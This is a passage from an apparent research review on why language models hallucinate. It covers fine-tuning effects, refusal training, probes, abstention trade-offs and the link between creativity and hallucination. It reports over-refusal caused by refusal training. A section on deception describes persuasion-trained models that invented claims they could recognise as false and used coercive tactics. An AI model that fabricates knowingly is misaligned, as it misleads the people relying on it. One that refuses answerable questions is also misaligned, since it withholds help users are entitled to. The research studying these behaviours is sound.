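Schulman's argument concerns facts that a model has never seen. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found a similar problem with facts that appear in the pretraining text but that the model has learned only weakly.

One experiment used only questions with the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them by how popular their subjects were, so that both halves taught the same answers. The popular half included a question about the occupation of Vanessa Angel, for example, and the other half included one about the occupation of the much more obscure Edwin Wallock. On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half.

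Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortcut. A model asked about an obscure person's occupation can ignore the name and output a common occupation. They prove that in a single-layer transformer, training on weakly learned facts can reduce attention to names, while training on strongly learned facts increases it. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, with less attention to names after training on the obscure half.

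The difference in accuracy was largest on less popular test questions, so obscure facts were poor training material even for answering questions about obscure facts. Training on more data did not always help. On history questions, the Llama model reached 61.4% accuracy after training on the half of the data it knew best, 58.8% after training on all of it and 55.6% after training on the half it knew least.

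Gekhman and colleagues found a limit to this advice. With early stopping, training only on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for "maybe known" facts. The two findings are compatible, because the better-known half of a dataset probably contains both kinds.

### Guessing habits and overwritten facts

It remained unclear whether training on new facts changes a model's habits or damages the knowledge it has stored. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models and found the same pattern in all three. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on facts the base model had known well peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. Without unknown facts in the training set, accuracy ended at 96%.

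One study tested three explanations for why fine-tuning on new facts makes a model less accurate about facts it already knew. Fine-tuning might teach a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, it might fill up limited storage, or the new facts might interfere with stored facts about similar things. The study taught a model which country each of many made-up places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The first two explanations predict about the same damage from both kinds of name, while interference predicts more from the realistic ones. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes.

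Names that mixed the two styles fell in between. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for realistic names. The loss was larger for naming styles whose internal representations in the base model more closely resembled those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which a fact links the representation of a name to an answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" also changes when the question is about Milan:

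change in score = η × a × ρ

Here η is the learning rate, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. Enough such changes can make "Greece" replace "Italy" as the model's answer for Milan. If the made-up name is a random code instead of Bergadena, ρ is small and the answer for Milan is hardly affected.

This is good evidence that new facts can interfere with old ones, but it doesn't entirely rule out the habit explanation. A model might learn to guess only about places with code-like names, which would also leave its answers about real places unharmed. However, the model's internal representations of real places changed about twice as much when the new places had realistic names, and interference explains this more easily.

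A more important limit is that Kaplan and colleagues measured losses only on facts the model had known well. Kang and colleagues studied facts the model lacked, and found that the labels on unfamiliar examples clearly changed whether it guessed. Interference can therefore explain why a model loses facts, but its guesses about facts it never had come from a learned habit of answering.

In their experiments with small models and invented people, Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly corrupted stored facts about others. They traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a transformer's factual knowledge.

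*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead emphasises attention, as Ghosal and colleagues do. The experiments mainly used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and fictional biographies with four kinds of fact, such as birth year and university. When all the training examples of one kind were unknown, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half. The damage grew slowly at first if some known examples of the same kind remained, but even a few unknown examples did severe damage if none did. The overall share of unknown facts can therefore be misleading, because a small share may do little harm when spread over many kinds of fact but a lot when it makes up all the examples of one kind.

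The model's attention to people's names fell along with its accuracy, and adding a small number of known facts late in training largely restored both. But the damage doesn't seem to require changes to the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, accuracy on old facts still fell to 78%. When they trained only the attention layers, it stayed at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. Changes in feed-forward layers can alter where later layers attend, so both accounts may describe parts of the same process.

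A model can learn new facts without losing many old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full set, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. This method, called self-distillation, cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned the new ones almost as well.

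The problem was also smaller with more typical training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on known facts was only 2.6 points below its starting level, though 7.4 points below the highest level in any run. With self-distillation or attention-only training, its accuracy ended above the starting level.

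Evidence about larger models is limited. Kaplan and colleagues studied models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model for supplementary checks. Neither study covers models near the current frontier, whose developers may already choose fine-tuning data with this problem in mind. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 chose fine-tuning examples that matched what the models had learned in pretraining.

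### Training on refusals, step by step

If the labels on unfamiliar examples determine what a model falls back on, a developer can find those examples and label them as uncertain. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, do this as follows:

1. Put each training question to the base model once.
2. Compare its answer with the correct one, and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
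3. Write out the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups with the usual loss.
5. In use, let the model answer, then ask whether it is sure and have it complete the sentence "I am".

A variant replaces the answers in the second group with an expression of uncertainty, as Gekhman and colleagues did. The main version still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, which could cause the damage described above, although Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data.

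Sorting questions by a single attempt can mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. A model that knows nothing about a set of four-option questions would still get about a quarter of them right, and those would be labelled "I am sure" in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model each question ten times and labelling the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This worked better in eight of twelve comparisons, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

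The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On subjects that were in the training data, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, but by less than one point in five of them. The table gives average precision on new subjects, where results were mixed.

| Base model | ParaRel, ordinary | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning |
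|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

Only the largest model improved substantially on both tests. Models trained on a mixture of five datasets also ranked their answers better on HaluEval, which was not in the mixture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a skill that carries over between tasks. That conclusion may be too strong, because the models are old and have at most 13 billion parameters, and two of them did worse on one of the new sets.

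On three sets of unanswerable questions, R-Tuning models refused to answer 87% to 99% of the questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%. These tests can't show whether the models also refuse questions they could answer.

### Why such training causes over-refusal

The main drawback of this method is needless refusals. It also flagged many correct answers in the earlier comparison of uncertainty flags. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) also reports significant over-refusal after refusal training, and traces part of it to conflicting labels on similar questions. Suppose a base model knows which province one small town is in but doesn't know this for a neighbouring town. The training data then pair one question with an answer and the other with "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions almost identically. If it can't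 tell them apart, it may learn to refuse both. Huang and colleagues' special REJ token avoids giving the whole answer a single label.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can add to the problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned safety refusals first and then learned to decline questions beyond their knowledge gave fewer correct answers and lost general ability. Models trained in the opposite order learned both kinds of refusal without a substantial loss.

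Refusal training can also fail to carry over to prompts with different wording. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping such an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

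The right labels also depend on what the model can look up. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies refusal training to models that receive retrieved documents with each question. One of its methods puts documents in the training prompts and uses refusal as the target only when the model lacks the knowledge to answer even with them. Labels based on the model's memory alone would train it to refuse questions that the documents answer.

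## Whether models can tell what they do not know

Refusal training works only as well as a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. If the model's internal state already distinguishes them reliably, hallucination comes mainly from how the model is trained and scored, and improving both should remove most of it. If it distinguishes them poorly, a model that abstains more will also withhold many correct answers, however developers score it.

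Researchers often measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of the confidence that 33 leading models stated in their answers, notes that AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but would have an AUROC of only 0.5.

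### Asking a model how confident it is

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. In the first, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the second, the researchers trained an extra output to estimate, from the question alone, what share of the model's sampled answers would be right.

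Both methods gave useful estimates. Answers that the largest model rated as more than 50% likely to be true were right more often than its answers overall. Larger models judged their own answers better, and models also judged an answer better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question. Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and did little to help models separate right answers from wrong ones.

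The second method carried over only partly to new tasks. When the model had been trained to make its estimates on trivia alone, they still helped identify which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions it could answer, but they were poorly calibrated on those tasks. The estimates rose, as they should, when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint.

A model's estimate of whether it will answer a question correctly may reflect how hard the question is for any model rather than what that model has learned. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had been trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The estimates therefore contain some information about the individual model, but general difficulty probably accounts for much of their accuracy.

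Models may need more than an option to decline. In one experiment, replacing one of the choices in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration.

A model has to judge both whether its answer is wrong and whether the question has an answer at all, which it may not if, for example, it rests on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that no single signal captures both. Many tests of abstention use unanswerable questions, and good results on those don't show that a model can tell whether its answer to an answerable question, such as a person's birthday, is right.

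### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have also looked in a model's internal activity for signs of whether it knows something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite the model's activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

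The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some directions in the models' internal activations were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller model, one direction responded to the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

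To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's internal state:

new state = old state + α × direction

Adding the unknown-name direction with strength α made the smaller model's assistant version refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Changing the model's weights so that it could no longer use this direction made refusals much rarer.

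Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could produce a hallucination. The unmodified assistant declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but answered 1 August 1994 when the direction was added.

The researchers found these directions in the base model, but the same directions controlled refusals in the assistant. Pretraining therefore seems to supply the recognition signal, and fine-tuning seems to connect it to refusal. This narrows the claim that models have no built-in way to decline, because the base model lacks the connection to refusal more than it lacks the signal.

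The evidence has limits. The changes to the internal state were about twice its normal size, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Recognising a name is also easier than recognising an error. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones among questions that a small assistant model had not refused. The best direction had an AUROC of 0.73 and also responded to text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

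*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) found a similar recognition signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model trained for reasoning. A single direction separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, reached 0.89, though the difference was within the margin of error. But steering the model with several such features induced hallucinations and did not improve its calibration, so a signal that researchers can read may not be one they can use to control the model.

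### A circuit that declines by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how a recognition signal can lead to an answer or a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

The researchers split the model's activity into features, much like the directions in the Gemma study, and traced which ones strengthened or weakened others. They describe the following process:

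1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user addresses the assistant, and pushes it towards an apology.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features that strengthen this push.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the first two groups and let the model answer "Basketball".

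In its plain-language summary, Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines to answer by default. Fine-tuning produced this default, since a prompt in the base-model format produced a guess instead.

The researchers tested the account by strengthening or weakening features while the model processed a question.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen the "known" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
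| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives a reply such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate the "unknown name" features | This alone does not cause a refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher | Strengthen the "known answer" features | The model hallucinates instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher | Weaken the "known" features substantially | The model eventually declines |

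Without any intervention, the model answered the question about Karpathy by naming a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him. The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which only roughly indicates whether the model can recall a particular fact.

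This suggests that some invented references may occur because the model fails to detect that recall has failed, and not only because data is missing or poorly stored. But the study traces only a few prompts in one model from 2024. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Familiar names with missing facts

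Cases like Karpathy's may be common among well-known subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that a model's internal activity mainly shows whether it is drawing on learned associations, not whether the result is true. For example, text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, where his political career began. This association can help a model answer a question about his career, but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".

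The researchers put 12,293 questions to Llama 3 8B and sorted its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how far the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. About 16% of the errors were associated.

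Standard detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, sometimes no better than chance. An overall figure can hide this weakness because 84% of the errors were unassociated. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on those errors and 0.6 on the rest would still have 0.85 overall.

Refusal training had the same problem. The researchers trained the model to refuse questions that had led to one kind of error while still answering the questions it had got right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions with unassociated errors but only 33% of those with associated errors.

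Associated errors also occur mostly on subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of all answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, but 14% of answers and 29% of errors about the most viewed subjects.

Associated errors and correct answers are similar partly by definition, since both depend heavily on the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and found similar patterns in parts of the model they had not used for sorting. The poor detection rates are a separate result. However, both models in the study have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish Obama's birthplace from his place of work more reliably.

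### The cost of imperfect separation

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, not by becoming better at recognising which facts they lack. They call models' limited ability to separate what they know from what they don't a discrimination gap, and conjecture that perfect separation may be impossible.

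In one review of published results, AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study, the average across 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.79. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 250 wrong, and its developer wants to reduce the errors to 50 by having it abstain whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% in this way meant losing 52% of the correct answers. The model would then give about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and abstain on the other 590 questions. The loss fell to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and to less than 5% only at 0.95 or above.

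A simple formula comes close to these results. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width,

share of correct answers kept = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(f))

where f is the share of errors that remain and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. Reducing 250 errors to 50 makes f equal to 0.2. With an AUROC of 0.71, the formula becomes Φ(0.78 − 0.84), or 0.48, so the model loses 52% of its correct answers. The table applies the formula to other targets for the same model.

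| Target error rate, from 25% | Correct answers lost at AUROC 0.71 | At 0.85 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 4% | under 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 11% | 2% |
| 5% | 52% | 27% | 7% |
| 1% | 83% | 61% | 28% |

Removing the last errors by abstaining loses more right answers than removing the first ones. Nearly eliminating errors therefore requires excellent separation of right answers from wrong ones, while a moderate cut does not. The error rate here is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains, so it understates how often the answers users receive are false. In the example with 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, about one in eight of those answers is still false.

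GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are old, and newer models may do better. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, checking whether two answers agreed cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% of questions, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Under the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, slightly above the range in the review. Grok 4's results correspond to about 0.78. Even at 0.86, reducing GPT-5's errors to 5% of questions would mean losing more than a third of its correct answers.

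A change in scoring can move a model's threshold for answering, but moving the threshold does not make the model better at separating what it knows from what it does not. This fits an earlier result on SimpleQA, where reinforcement learning with stated penalties made a model abstain more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable.

Yona and colleagues also point to a plot of leading models' results on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Most of the models rarely abstain and make many errors, a few abstain often and answer fewer questions correctly, and none combines high accuracy with few errors. This is weaker evidence for the gap because the plot only shows how models behave, and a model that could perfectly tell its errors from its correct answers might still guess if its training had rewarded guessing.

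### Whether better probes could close the gap

Poor results from probes, which read a model's internal activity, are more direct evidence. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors of this kind and found that most of the apparent success of the best existing method came from spurious correlations in the test data. Detectors also still performed poorly on new kinds of data. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that when probes judged statements more accurately than a model's own outputs did, the reason was often better calibration in uncertain cases, not hidden knowledge of the truth.

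These failures show that current probes are unreliable outside their training conditions, but they don't prove that the model lacks the information. Yona and colleagues accept that better probes might let models abstain while withholding fewer correct answers, but doubt that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) shows that even an imperfect signal can be useful. It uses probes to reward a model for good corrections and retractions of its own claims. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system chose the best of 32 attempts at each intervention. Most of this reduction depended on the added correction process. Inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing accounted for 35 percentage points, and the corrections resolving errors accounted for 13. The other 10 came from the model itself hallucinating less.

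Yona and colleagues propose hedging as an alternative to abstaining. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. Withholding them all would prevent 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers. If the model instead gives all the answers and clearly expresses doubt, it keeps the 60 correct ones, and the 40 errors are no longer hallucinations in the sense used here, because the model does not state them confidently. A model can do this without knowing which answers are true, because it only has to match its wording to its internal confidence.

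That is an easier goal, but it does not help with errors like a wrong birthplace for Obama if the model is confident about them. It also requires hedges that vary with confidence, since users could not tell which answers to trust more if the model hedged them all equally.

### Errors that persist and errors that do not

Researchers can also find out what a model has stored by asking the same question in different words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model's first answer was wrong, the study tried paraphrases, different instructions and different ways of sampling the answer, without adding hints.

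The original error was classed as recoverable if any paraphrase of the question produced the right answer, and as persistent if every paraphrase produced a confident wrong answer. The study uses "confabulation" only for persistent errors and calls recoverable ones "semantic illusions". In a third group of questions, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. The table gives each group's share of the questions that the models first got wrong, using about ten paraphrases per question.

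| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only requests for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One also invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The invitation moved nearly all the persistent errors into the third group. This supports the view that much hallucination is habit, because once an instruction allowed it, the models could express doubt on most of the questions they never answered correctly. But a question went into that group if a model expressed doubt in any version, so the result does not show that the models would reliably abstain when asked only once. It also does not show how often the invitation would make them doubt correct answers.

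The recoverable share may also include lucky guesses. A typical recoverable question received a right answer in only 17% of paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. In the other direction, Kim and colleagues note that more paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one, so the persistent share is an upper limit on the knowledge that the models cannot access.

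Other evidence supports the idea that some errors are failures of recall. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examined questions that a model answered correctly with some prompts and wrongly with others. When the model answered wrongly, the correct answer had still been the top candidate at some layer 30% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered correctly.

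Models can also go wrong when they have all the information they need. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions in which an obvious cue points to the wrong choice. In a similar example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Abstaining would be a poor remedy for these errors because the model has enough information to answer.

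The errors that persisted after the models were invited to say "I don't know" are the hardest to deal with. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them, compared with 36% of recoverable errors. Uncertainty-based methods corrected only 2% of the persistent errors they detected, compared with 30% of the recoverable ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors. These results come from two fairly small models, but they suggest that the discrimination gap is concentrated in a minority of errors that a model makes without any outward sign of doubt.

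### Whether hallucinating models are being deceptive

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares a model's hallucinations to a student's guesses in an exam. In his account, the model gives its best guess while recognising that the guess is unlikely to be right. He writes that a model activates features related to deception while it hallucinates. He considered calling hallucinations lies but decided against it because the model has no better answer to hide.

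The studies of known and unknown names support the comparison with guessing better than they support the claim about deception. The features they identify represent familiar names, unfamiliar names, undisclosed information and an inability to answer. These features indicate recognition or ignorance, and in Karpathy's case the recognition signal seems to have been wrong.

A lie detector reading alone would not establish deception. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) reports that earlier detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another, and cites Smith and Chughtai's (2025) argument that strategic deception is fundamentally hard to distinguish from a reflexive response. Liu and colleagues found three kinds of disagreement in cases where a probe labels a statement false but the model's output affirms it. They call these confabulation, deception and heterogeneity, so a mismatch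 alone does not show that a model is lying.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) asks Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of Australia, either directly or with an instruction to lie. When told to lie, the model partly forms the false answer in its middle layers before it produces the first word. It can also give the right answer when asked directly, whereas a model that invents a stranger's birthday may have no right answer to conceal.

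Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested whether models recognise their own fabrications. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and persuade a simulated juror to convict. The reward depended on how far the juror's belief moved and, to a small extent, on formatting. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one to more than six per trial.

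The researchers then gave the models the evidence and asked whether each invented claim was true. They counted a claim as deception if the model could identify it as false and as hallucination if the model accepted it as true, and they found both. Fabrications from later in training were easier to identify, but the models became worse at identifying any given set of fabrications as training continued. They also made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor than when asked without that role.

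This test can overstate deception, because a model that recognises a false claim afterwards may not have recognised it while writing. The models were also rewarded for persuasion and could check their claims against a list of evidence. The test is therefore good evidence that training can produce fabrications that a model can recognise, but it provides little evidence about ordinary questions whose answers a model has to recall.

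In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models to detect fabrications. Detection became almost perfect, but the models used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half without significantly improving detection. Even a model that can recognise its own falsehoods may continue to produce them unless its training discourages it from doing so.

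### What would settle the question

Abstention rates alone can't show whether habit or poor separation matters more, since either could explain a confident error. In a better experiment, researchers would control which facts appear in the models' training text, so they would know which questions each model had a chance to learn. They would then train the best available probe on some topics and test it on others, reporting results separately for unfamiliar names and for familiar names with missing facts. Comparing models trained on different facts would show whether the probe detects gaps in each model's knowledge or only hard questions.

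The researchers could also train the same models with penalties for errors and compare their answers with the results the probe makes possible. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the full curve of correct answers kept against errors remaining, because a method that only makes a model abstain more moves it to another point on the same curve. If a probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 or more on new topics while the model continued to guess, habit and incentive would be the main problem. If probes and training both stalled near 0.85 as models grew, and most of the shortfall came from questions about familiar names where the model lacked the facts, the case for a lasting discrimination gap would be much stronger.

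## Experiments on tasks that pull against accuracy

The demands of a task may also lead a model to state a falsehood. A good short story needs invented details, a request for ten references calls for ten titles, and a user who asks for code that uses a certain package assumes that the package exists. The impossibility proofs don't show how often such demands cause errors in practice. Perhaps a model can invent details in a story and keep to the facts when it answers a question, as long as the prompt makes the task clear.

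### Suppressing the components that help with stories

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that help it write creative stories also make it answer factual questions wrongly. They studied two assistant models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Two writing tasks measured creativity. The first gives the model three cue words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and asks for a story of at most five sentences that avoids the obvious plot, in this case filling up a vehicle at a petrol station. The score, called surprise, measures how far the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next. In the second, the model revises a story to fit between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result.

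The researchers then suppressed one component at a time, either an attention head or a quarter of a feed-forward layer. They replaced the component's output with its average, so that it no longer depended on the text. For each task, they ranked the components by how much suppressing them reduced creativity. They then combined the two rankings and kept the top ten components for each model.

Finally, they suppressed each of these components while the models answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. Accuracy rose on both sets for several of the ten components. For example, with one attention head suppressed, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in Star Wars as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. As a control, the researchers suppressed 200 randomly chosen components. The gains from suppressing those creativity components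 were well outside the range of accuracy changes in the control.

Answer length hardly changed, so shorter answers don't explain the gains. The models also predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, with perplexity rising from 6.50 to 6.51 for Qwen and from 6.40 to 6.41 for Llama.

However, only some of the top ten components showed the effect, so a component can matter for creative writing without harming accuracy. The random components used as a control apparently came from the whole model, while the four Llama components for which the paper lists corrected answers are all in layers 11 to 16 of 32. Choosing random components from only those layers would have made the control stricter.

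### Steering towards and away from creativity

Glazer and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to creativity. For each of 50 sets of cue words, they collected one story written with the creative prompt and one with a plain prompt, then took the difference between the average internal states for the two groups of stories. They added this direction to the model's internal state, or subtracted it, while the model answered TriviaQA questions. The table gives the results at the two strongest settings and with no steering.

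| Model | Measure | Away from creativity | No steering | Towards creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA accuracy | 54.2% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Surprise in stories | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA accuracy | 50.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Surprise in stories | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity at full strength raised accuracy by four or five points and lowered the surprise score by about a quarter. Results at intermediate strengths were less regular, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result at any single strength. At three quarters of full strength, for example, Llama's surprise score was even lower (0.036), but its accuracy was the same as without steering.

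A second direction, which separated wrong answers from right ones on 500 TriviaQA questions, closely matched the creativity direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. The researchers compared both with a direction that separated positive from negative film reviews. In Llama it was nearly unrelated to either, but in Qwen its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.46. So directions can overlap considerably for reasons unrelated to creativity or truth, which makes Qwen's 0.74 somewhat less striking.

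The creativity direction may partly represent avoiding the obvious, because the creative prompt told the model to avoid the most obvious story. That could lead to wrong answers on trivia questions, where the obvious answer is often right. In that case, the model would be favoring less likely words in both tasks rather than drawing on a capacity for invention. The same direction also raised Llama's score on a test of unusual uses for everyday objects from 19.3 to 28.6. This is some evidence that the direction represents creativity, but unusual uses are also less obvious ones.

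Hallucination here means a wrong short answer. The prompt called for "a single word or phrase" and gave no option to decline, so the experiments don't show whether creativity makes a model more confident or less likely to abstain. The experiments also covered only two mid-sized models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is built into current models, and that reducing hallucination by targeting these components will make models somewhat less creative. That holds if the components are suppressed for every prompt, but software could suppress them only for factual questions and leave them active for stories. More importantly, the components lowered accuracy even though the prompt plainly asked for a short factual answer, so specifying the task did not fully switch them off.

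### An uneven relation in the output

Earlier studies compared only what models wrote, and the relation they found between creativity and hallucination depended on the task and the method. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) asked four Llama models questions with at least three correct answers, 50 times each. They measured creativity by the number of distinct correct answers and hallucination by the share of wrong answers. Both increased when they raised the temperature, which flattens the probabilities used to draw each token. This would happen even if creativity and error had nothing else in common, because flatter probabilities make unlikely answers more likely, whether right or wrong.

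*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) applied three hallucination-reduction methods to programming problems, and two of them to story writing as well. If accuracy and originality were simply opposed, all three methods should have reduced originality.

| Method | How it works | Typical effect on originality |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, asks itself checking questions and revises | Up by 2–8%, and by as much as 12.5% for the smallest model |
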